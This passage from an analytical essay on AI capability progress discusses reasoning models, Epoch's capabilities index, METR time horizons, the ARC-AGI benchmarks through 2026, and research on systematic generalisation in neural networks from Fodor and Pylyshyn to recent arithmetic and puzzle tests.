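Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an "ability". As Yue and colleagues point out, even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts, so any line between ability and luck depends on how many attempts are allowed. Usefulness depends mostly on the first attempt. Someone who can't check 128 answers gets nothing from the one correct answer among them, so sharpening can make a worthless model valuable without teaching it anything new.

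### How large was the jump?

The ECI allows a rough test. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a gain of 3.8 points in 15 months. o1-preview scored 135.8 just 84 days later, a gain of 5.8 points, and the full o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024. Epoch refits the index from time to time, so an earlier edition of the table gives gains of 4.2 points for the 15-month period and 5.2 for the 84-day period.

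AI Impacts' method converts these gains into years of past progress, but the result depends heavily on the earlier rate chosen. The rate of 8.3 points a year in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, whose analysis goes back to December 2021.

| Earlier rate | Points a year | Jump by o1-preview | Jump by o1 in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
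| Epoch's trend for models without reasoning | 6.4 | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Epoch's trend up to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |

The top row probably exaggerates, since it starts from GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, longer than any model since. Measuring from that lead makes the following period look slow and the next advance look sudden. The other two rows include more models and agree fairly well. They suggest that o1-preview brought progress about half a year early, and the full o1 one to one and a half years early.

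The 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so its jump could have been equal to anything from almost no progress to about 11 months of progress on the 8.3-point trend.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide a better-controlled comparison because they share a base model. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. Reasoning training therefore added about 6.6 points, roughly a year of progress at 6.4 points a year, while adding only about 18% to V3's training compute. The real effect may be larger, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 on some reasoning written by an earlier R1 model.

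A jump of about a year is a tenth of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and far short of a leap from pattern matching to general intelligence.

### Why Epoch's date comes before o1

The record has also risen faster since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Epoch's best estimate is that the acceleration began on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Taken literally, the estimate rules out o1 as the cause, because even its 90% interval ends on 19 August.

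But Epoch's calculation allowed the trend to bend but not jump. A continuous line can match a sudden rise in scores only by steepening beforehand. If the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April, the new line is about 3 points above the old one by 12 September. That is close to how far o1-preview scored above the earlier trend, so a jump in September could easily appear as a bend in April. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also warns that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break implies.

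Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed the restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted later scores. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't firmly establish a jump.

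The three measures depend a lot on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training by reward works best. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts, without tools, to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning task. Epoch notes that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but also that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results.

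Reasoning explains much of the faster pace, but not all of it. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning in general and more computing for each answer. Models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning improved faster too. Their best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. Some of that gain may have come from training ordinary models on text from reasoning models, as DeepSeek did, and some probably came from larger models and better data.

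### METR's time horizons

The time horizon hardly jumped when reasoning models arrived. In METR's original results, which Epoch lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of about 22 minutes in September. At the growth rate since GPT-4, one doubling about every 260 days, that gain would take about 64 days. The two releases were 84 days apart, so progress was slightly below the trend. Six weeks later, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes.

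DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. V3 had a time horizon of about 18 minutes and R1 about 27, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. METR's tasks are mostly in software and require a model to use tools over many steps, while early reasoning models had trained mainly on self-contained problems.

The acceleration came afterwards. The horizon was 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%.

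METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow have changed as it revised its tasks. In March 2025 it reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the difference comes from measuring the same models again. The revision lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 137 minutes to 214. Those two changes alone shorten the doubling time between the models from 187 days to 148. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice, which cut its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%.

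The suite has also run short of difficult tasks. Globaia, which keeps a dashboard of AI indicators, puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR regards figures above 16 hours as less reliable. The horizon can therefore show that progress sped up between 2024 and early 2026, but not whether the pace has changed since.

### Who used the reasoning models?

Step-by-step reasoning went from a first demonstration in January 2022 to general release in a little under three years. Paying ChatGPT users could use o1-preview from September 2024, and anyone could use R1 for free from January 2025. Each stage was useful before the next arrived, as Christiano's view predicts. There was no agreed test for reasoning, although o1 was the first model to outscore the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the GPQA questions.

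People comparing anonymous answers for OpenAI preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. This limited o1-preview's appeal, since customers in the InstructGPT study had mostly asked for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

ChatGPT grew faster after o1-preview was released. It had gained about 11 million weekly users a month up to August 2024, then about 25 million a month up to December. But few people used the reasoning models. Altman wrote in August 2025 that before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of those on the main paid plan used one on a given day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, so reasoning can't have attracted most of them. Within days of GPT-5's release, the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically, whereas users previously had to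 choose a separate model from a menu.

The clearest gains in use came when companies combined reasoning with tools. OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, could search, read and change its plan for many minutes at a time, which the 2023 plugins could not. Revenue from coding agents also climbed through 2025 and 2026, well after o1-preview. By then the models had received much more reinforcement learning, often on tasks with tools, and had better harnesses. The delay counts against the idea that reasoning was the last missing ingredient, because several other parts of these systems still needed work.

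## Learning a new rule from a few examples: the ARC tests, 2019 to 2026

Reasoning models were trained mostly on mathematics and programming, where many problems resemble ones that people have already solved. François Chollet, then at Google, thought AI's real gap was its inability to work out a rule that was new to both the system and its developers.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that researchers were measuring skill when they wanted to measure intelligence. A person's skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn, because the person had to learn the game, but a chess program's skill is not, because developers can reach almost any level of play with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. If two systems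 start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one that then plays better is more intelligent.

François Chollet proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach it. He later argued that language models failed the test because they store millions of small programs and retrieve the one that fits the prompt, but cannot combine several into a new program for a new problem.

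### A puzzle to solve

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair a "before" and an "after", followed by a new "before" grid. The solver has to draw the matching "after" grid exactly. Here is a simplified version of one of Chollet's puzzles, with each grid reduced to a line of ten squares:

- In a row, red is in square 2 and blue in square 9. Afterwards red is in square 8 and blue is still in 9.
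- In a column, red is in square 1 at the top and blue in square 6. Afterwards red is in square 5 and blue is still in 6.
- In a new row, blue is in square 3 and red in square 10. Where does red end up?

Red slides towards blue until they touch, so red ends up in square 4. The rule "move six squares to the right" also fits the first pair, but not the second.

The puzzles use no words or school knowledge, only ideas that Chollet thought people are born with, such as that objects persist, agents have goals, and things can be counted or reflected. He wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private so developers could not prepare for them. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

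### Four years near zero, then o3

The table gives scores on this first version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The sets of puzzles differ slightly from row to row.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 2024 | o1-preview and o1 | At most 32% | – |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a program search | 53% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
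| December 2024 | The same, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |

Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize to run contests on the test, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5. The o3 costs are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised as OpenAI published prices for related models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted an early figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

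The cheaper run of o3 scored 23 points above the best earlier system using a language model, which had reached 53%. Programs that tried many combinations of operations had reached up to 50% years before. The same run scored 70.7 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI's GPT models had gained only 5 points in four years, so at that rate o3 was about 56 years ahead of the trend, but a rate measured at the very bottom of a scale is a poor baseline. On the ECI, o1 was only one to one and a half years ahead of its trend in the same month.

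Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, and his explanation was nearly the same as the missing-gear argument. He wrote that models need both knowledge and the ability to recombine it to adapt to new problems, and that earlier models had more than enough knowledge. He thought the o series had added the ability to recombine it, and that no amount of extra computing would have given GPT-4 that ability.

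He didn't think o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. He also expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test. He wrote that AGI would have arrived when it was no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Search and test-time training

Chollet guessed that o3 searched among chains of thought, with the model writing many partial solutions and a second model selecting which to continue. In the sliding puzzle, one chain might start from the rule "red moves right", fail on the second example and be dropped in favour of a chain that starts from "red moves towards blue". Such a search would explain why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

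Chollet acknowledged that he was speculating, and a month later DeepSeek's R1 gave reason to doubt his guess by matching o1 in mathematics with no separate search. He also thought that o3 depended on reasoning written or labelled by people, but R1-Zero did not use any.

Searching among real programs has one advantage over searching among chains of thought, because a computer can run each program on the examples to see whether it works. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, researcher Jeremy Berman's 53% system combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them.

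Test-time training changes the model itself. Given a puzzle with three solved pairs, a program can hide one "after" grid at a time and have the model predict it from the other two pairs. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. The program trains the model briefly on these exercises, has it answer the real question and then usually discards the changes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares many systems and concludes that the strongest combine program search with this kind of adaptation, but still don't generalise reliably from one version of ARC to the next.

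### A harder version and an interactive one

ARC-AGI-2, introduced in 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder for machines. For each puzzle, at least two members of the public found the solution without training. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73 a puzzle, and xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16% at $2 to $4 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Less than a year later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

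ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games that have no instructions. A player has to try actions, notice what each one does, guess the goal and then reach it. People solved all of the games.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

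The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 20 actions where that player needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A model with a very low score may therefore have solved some levels, but with many more actions than the human player.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's own context management, which for OpenAI's models preserves reasoning between actions and compresses long histories.

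| Date | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of Astra's Standard run at about $26,000 and of the higher-scoring run at about $19,000. The model had less work to do when it kept its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6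 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the September figures.

OpenAI titled its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but Sol's 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two figures probably don't come from the same set of games.

Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that companies report them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He is right to reject harnesses built for the benchmark, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 99.9% score is legitimate by his rule, but the Standard figure is still better for comparing companies.

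Training could also have inflated the recent scores. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, and could have trained it on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later.

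### Did the goalposts move?

After each success, ARC Prize has released a harder test and declined to call the winner AGI. People complained about such behaviour before ARC existed. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who, whenever a computer did something new, said it wasn't thinking.

Chollet answered her in 2019 that no skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, since its makers may have supplied the skill directly, so critics of a chess program were right to be unimpressed. He made an exception for a task that consists of learning a broad range of new skills, and ARC was his attempt at such a task. His argument therefore justifies dismissing success at chess, but it does much less to justify introducing a new version of ARC.

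He has a better defence in the same paper, which lists the first test's weaknesses. He warned that scores might not predict success at other tasks and that the test might be solvable by shortcuts. He also wanted an interactive version that would measure how much feedback a solver needed. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that proposal, which he made five years before o3's results gave him a motive to change the test.

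The first ARC test was a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because it counted correct grids and he had defined intelligence as efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and o3's best run cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as a person. By the end of 2024, cheap contest entries could together solve 81% of the private puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 improves on the first test by counting actions, but it still doesn't account for how much similar practice a model had in training.

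The interpretation of a pass did change. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a system that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations and would be practically valuable, though he called this highly speculative. By 2024 he was describing ARC as a research tool and not an acid test for AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. After Astra, it noted that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

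The ingredient seems to have arrived in parts. By the end of 2024, models could infer rules from fixed examples at great expense, and by 2026 they could do so cheaply. In 2026 they could also learn by exploration, at least in small games. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Ordinary people don't find either of these easy, so such a test would abandon the standard Chollet set in 2024, which called for tasks that ordinary people find easy.

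Other critics object to the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a mostly sympathetic dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. The Witness results give that worry some support.

### Scores and useful work

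If the ability to recombine knowledge was the missing ingredient, models should have become much more useful once they had it. The December 2024 version of o3 can't have caused such a jump, because OpenAI instead released a different and weaker version in April 2025. GPT-5, which scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1, reached hundreds of millions of people that August, but ChatGPT's growth slowed in the autumn.

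Models were already useful in many ways while their ARC-AGI-3 scores were still low. GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% when, according to OpenAI, it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called such models fantastic at code and multi-step work, and wondered how one could fail at games most people can beat.

Astra then scored eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, but made no comparable gain on other tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, though Astra took about half as long per task. TNW reports that Astra only equalled Sol on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It did better than Sol on long office tasks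 and worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Chollet said in 2019 that working solvers would show whether ARC scores predict real-world usefulness. So far they have predicted it poorly, although this evidence still comes from test scores and Astra had been available to customers for only a few weeks.

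## Arithmetic and systematic generalisation, 1988 to 2026

Someone who understands a rule can usually apply it to cases they have never seen. A child who can carry digits in three-digit sums doesn't need a new lesson for four-digit ones. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing in the design of a neural network gives us reason to expect it to generalise in this way.

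### The phrase book

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps of this kind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
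2. A symbol system explains why. Both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same rules.
3. A neural network does not explain it. One unit may stand for the first thought and another for the second, and nothing in the design ensures that a network with one will have the other.
4. An engineer could build a network that does combine parts by rules, but it would then only be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

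They concluded that the mind, at the level psychologists study, is not a neural network.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, attacked the third premise, pointing out that network researchers had often tried to represent structure. The fourth premise makes the argument very hard to refute by building a network, because a defender can say that any successful one merely implements a symbol system. But the third premise suggests a testable claim, that networks trained in the ordinary way will have gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about minds and made no forecast about useful machines.

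### Jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, looked for such gaps. They wrote a tiny language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and had networks translate each command into a series of actions. One command is "jump opposite left and walk thrice":

- "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
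- "Walk thrice" means WALK WALK WALK.
- "And" joins the two: LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

The networks were recurrent, as was then standard in machine translation. Their scores depended almost entirely on which commands Lake and Baroni left out of the training set.

| Commands kept for the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
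| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every sort of combination. The network could not carry out "jump twice". It did better with "turn left", because the same action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", but the mistakes were odd. For example, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

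Lake and Baroni conceded that the "jump" test might be too opaque, since little in the training set showed that jumping was an action like walking. When they added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set, the score on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn the pattern, but gradually and from many examples, where a person would need one.

Later studies complicated the result. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested a network on new combinations of words it already knew well from other combinations, and found that it generalised considerably but still not systematically. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no rule either.

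### Sums with more digits

Arithmetic tests systematic generalisation because carrying works the same way in every column. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested the model on a new sum after showing it some solved ones.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

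GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model had learned part of the method. Part of the trouble was how GPT-3 split numbers into pieces. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains that language models split long numbers at unpredictable places, so the columns don't line up.

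Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. Training it on the written working gave the same result, and two much longer training runs, costing $50,000 and $40,000, didn't help. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size it hadn't been trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was mostly matching pieces of calculation it had seen in training.

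They also argued that long calculations are bound to fail, because errors add up over many steps as they do over the hours of a long task. A model with an error rate ε of 1% per step that never recovers finishes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. They then allowed the model a chance c, at each step, of getting back on track after a mistake. The probability s of being right after n steps is then at most

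s_n = (1 − ε − c) s_(n−1) + c

which settles at c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c would be tiny, because recovery would be a matter of luck. But suppose a model checks its work and repairs an existing mistake 9% of the time at each step. With the same 1% error rate, its accuracy never falls below 90%, however long the calculation. The argument is therefore only as strong as the assumption that models don't check their work, and reasoning models, first released the following year, do.

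### Three answers to the gaps

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. For 48 + 57, the model would write that 8 + 7 is 15, put down 5 and carry 1, then add 4 + 5 + 1 to get 10, for an answer of 105. The scratchpad greatly improved the models' performance at long addition and at running computer programs step by step. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have had little reason to object to the method, since they attributed people's failures on very long sentences to limited memory and noted that pencil and paper help.

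A scratchpad lets a model record its results, but it doesn't ensure that the model applies the rule to longer problems. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) trained the model DeBERTa on sums with up to five digits. It scored nearly 100% on those and 0% on longer ones, even when trained on detailed steps. A system trained on demonstrations of every action, including moving from one digit to the next, stayed at 100% up to 30 digits. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that scratchpads grow with the calculation and can become hard to use reliably.

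*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) largely solved SCAN by having a model break each command into smaller ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in that order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. A version of GPT-3 trained on code scored at least 99% this way, including on the long commands that the recurrent networks had failed on. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it scored 16%.

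The prompts contained 8 examples of splitting a command and 14 of translating one, chosen to cover the meaning of every word in SCAN, so people had supplied much of the analysis. The model had also been trained on many ordinary English uses of "jump", so the test no longer measured how a network handles a new word.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem of new words in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on many small invented languages. For each language, the network was given a few examples and had to carry out a new instruction. Because the words' meanings changed each time, memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn a general way to combine words.

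They then gave 25 people and the network the same test, with 14 examples in a made-up language and 10 new instructions. People gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. Both made some of the same kinds of mistake, partly because the training had included human-like errors. On the parts of SCAN that test new words, including "jump", the error rate was below 1%, but the method did not solve SCAN's test of longer commands.

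This seems to answer the third premise well if the premise is about what networks can learn. It is a weaker answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question of why minds in general should be systematic, because Lake and Baroni had to train for systematicity.

### Kiwis, disks and river crossings

By 2024, language models were doing so well on GSM8K's school word problems that critics suspected memorisation. To make GSM-Symbolic, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also tested models on problems with an added remark that didn't affect the answer. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentioned that five of the last day's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

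| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers is the more direct test of systematicity, and it hardly affected the best models. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so even the small model's drop is not much larger than chance could produce. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores substantially, but this tests whether a model can tell which information is relevant, and a pupil who expects every number in a school problem to matter might also subtract the kiwis.

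Apple researchers caused a larger dispute in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more.

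*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models had run out of space to write. A 15-disk puzzle needs 32,767 moves. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. The paper calls this testing preliminary. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the paper with Anthropic's Claude Opus, later described it as a joke paper that contained errors.

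The limit on output can explain only part of the result. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a model with 64,000 tokens runs out between 12 and 13 disks. But models were already failing at around 8 to 10 disks, where the list of moves needs at most about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) let models solve the puzzle in short stages and found that they still had trouble at around 8 disks. A correct program doesn't prove that a model could carry out the steps either, since many textbooks include programs for this puzzle. The Apple researchers reported that models did no better when given the method, either on the Tower of Hanoi or on a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers.

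The rebuttal was right about the river-crossing puzzle. Pairs, each made up of a person and their agent, must cross in a boat, and no person may be with another pair's agent unless their own is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the original tests marked models as failing when they didn't solve it. The Apple researchers answered that the models had already failed on smaller, solvable versions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested only solvable puzzles and found that models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Both findings can be true, because a large puzzle with a roomy boat has a repetitive solution, while a small one with a cramped boat may require search.

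Apple's claim now holds only in a narrower form, that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of simple steps. An 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish only 8% of such puzzles without an error. Many people would also make mistakes, and by Fodor and Pylyshyn's own reasoning about memory, such mistakes do not show that someone does not know the rule.

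### Olympiad medals and wrong sums

Language models got better at ordinary addition without any new mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models that had no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. They scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. The largest had 70 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

A model's accuracy on harder arithmetic depends on how much working it writes. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as right only if its first 15 significant digits were correct. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximum reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.2% with maximum reasoning. On standard deviations, which combine many small calculations, GPT-5 got only 34.4% right with maximum reasoning.

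At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Demis Hassabis said in February 2026 that such systems "sometimes can still make mistakes on elementary maths" if someone asks the question in a certain way, as Sharma reported in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* (2026).

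The same happened with research-level problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43.

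### Programs, proof checkers and the neurosymbolic claim

Gary Marcus and others argued that neural networks would need to be combined with symbolic systems. Program-aided language models, introduced by Luyu Gao and colleagues in November 2022, are a simple example of that combination. The model interprets a word problem and writes a short Python program, which the computer runs to do the arithmetic. On GSM8K, this raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0%. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, the gap widened to 23% with chain of thought against 61% with programs.

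Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a more ambitious hybrid. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A neural network suggests steps, a search tries combinations of them, and Lean rejects any that don't follow. The network then trains on the proofs that pass. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry together scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

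Both systems are evidence that combining the two kinds of machinery is useful, but not that it is necessary. The models that won gold medals a year later read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the human time limit and, according to OpenAI, without tools. An explicit symbolic component therefore produced good results sooner on large sums and formal proofs, but Olympiad mathematics did not require one.

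A defender of the critics has two replies. The first is that symbolic software still helped during training, since programs check many of the answers for which reasoning models earn rewards. That is true, but checking a model's answers with a program doesn't make the model a hybrid, just as an answer key doesn't make a student one. The second reply is Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth premise. A model that writes "carry 1" and reads it again two lines later is handling symbols, so perhaps it is only implementing a symbol system. This may well be right as a description, but a defender who accepts it can no longer claim that engineers have to build the symbol system in, because these models learned to do it from text and rewards.

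In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested either adding structure to networks or training them on many related tasks. Their 2023 study succeeded with the second approach.

A hybrid system that passes arithmetic to a calculator is still the better choice when answers must be exact. A calculator multiplies two 15-digit numbers correctly every time with very little computation, while GPT-5 needs a long chain of reasoning and still gets about 2% of cases wrong.

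### What people did with it

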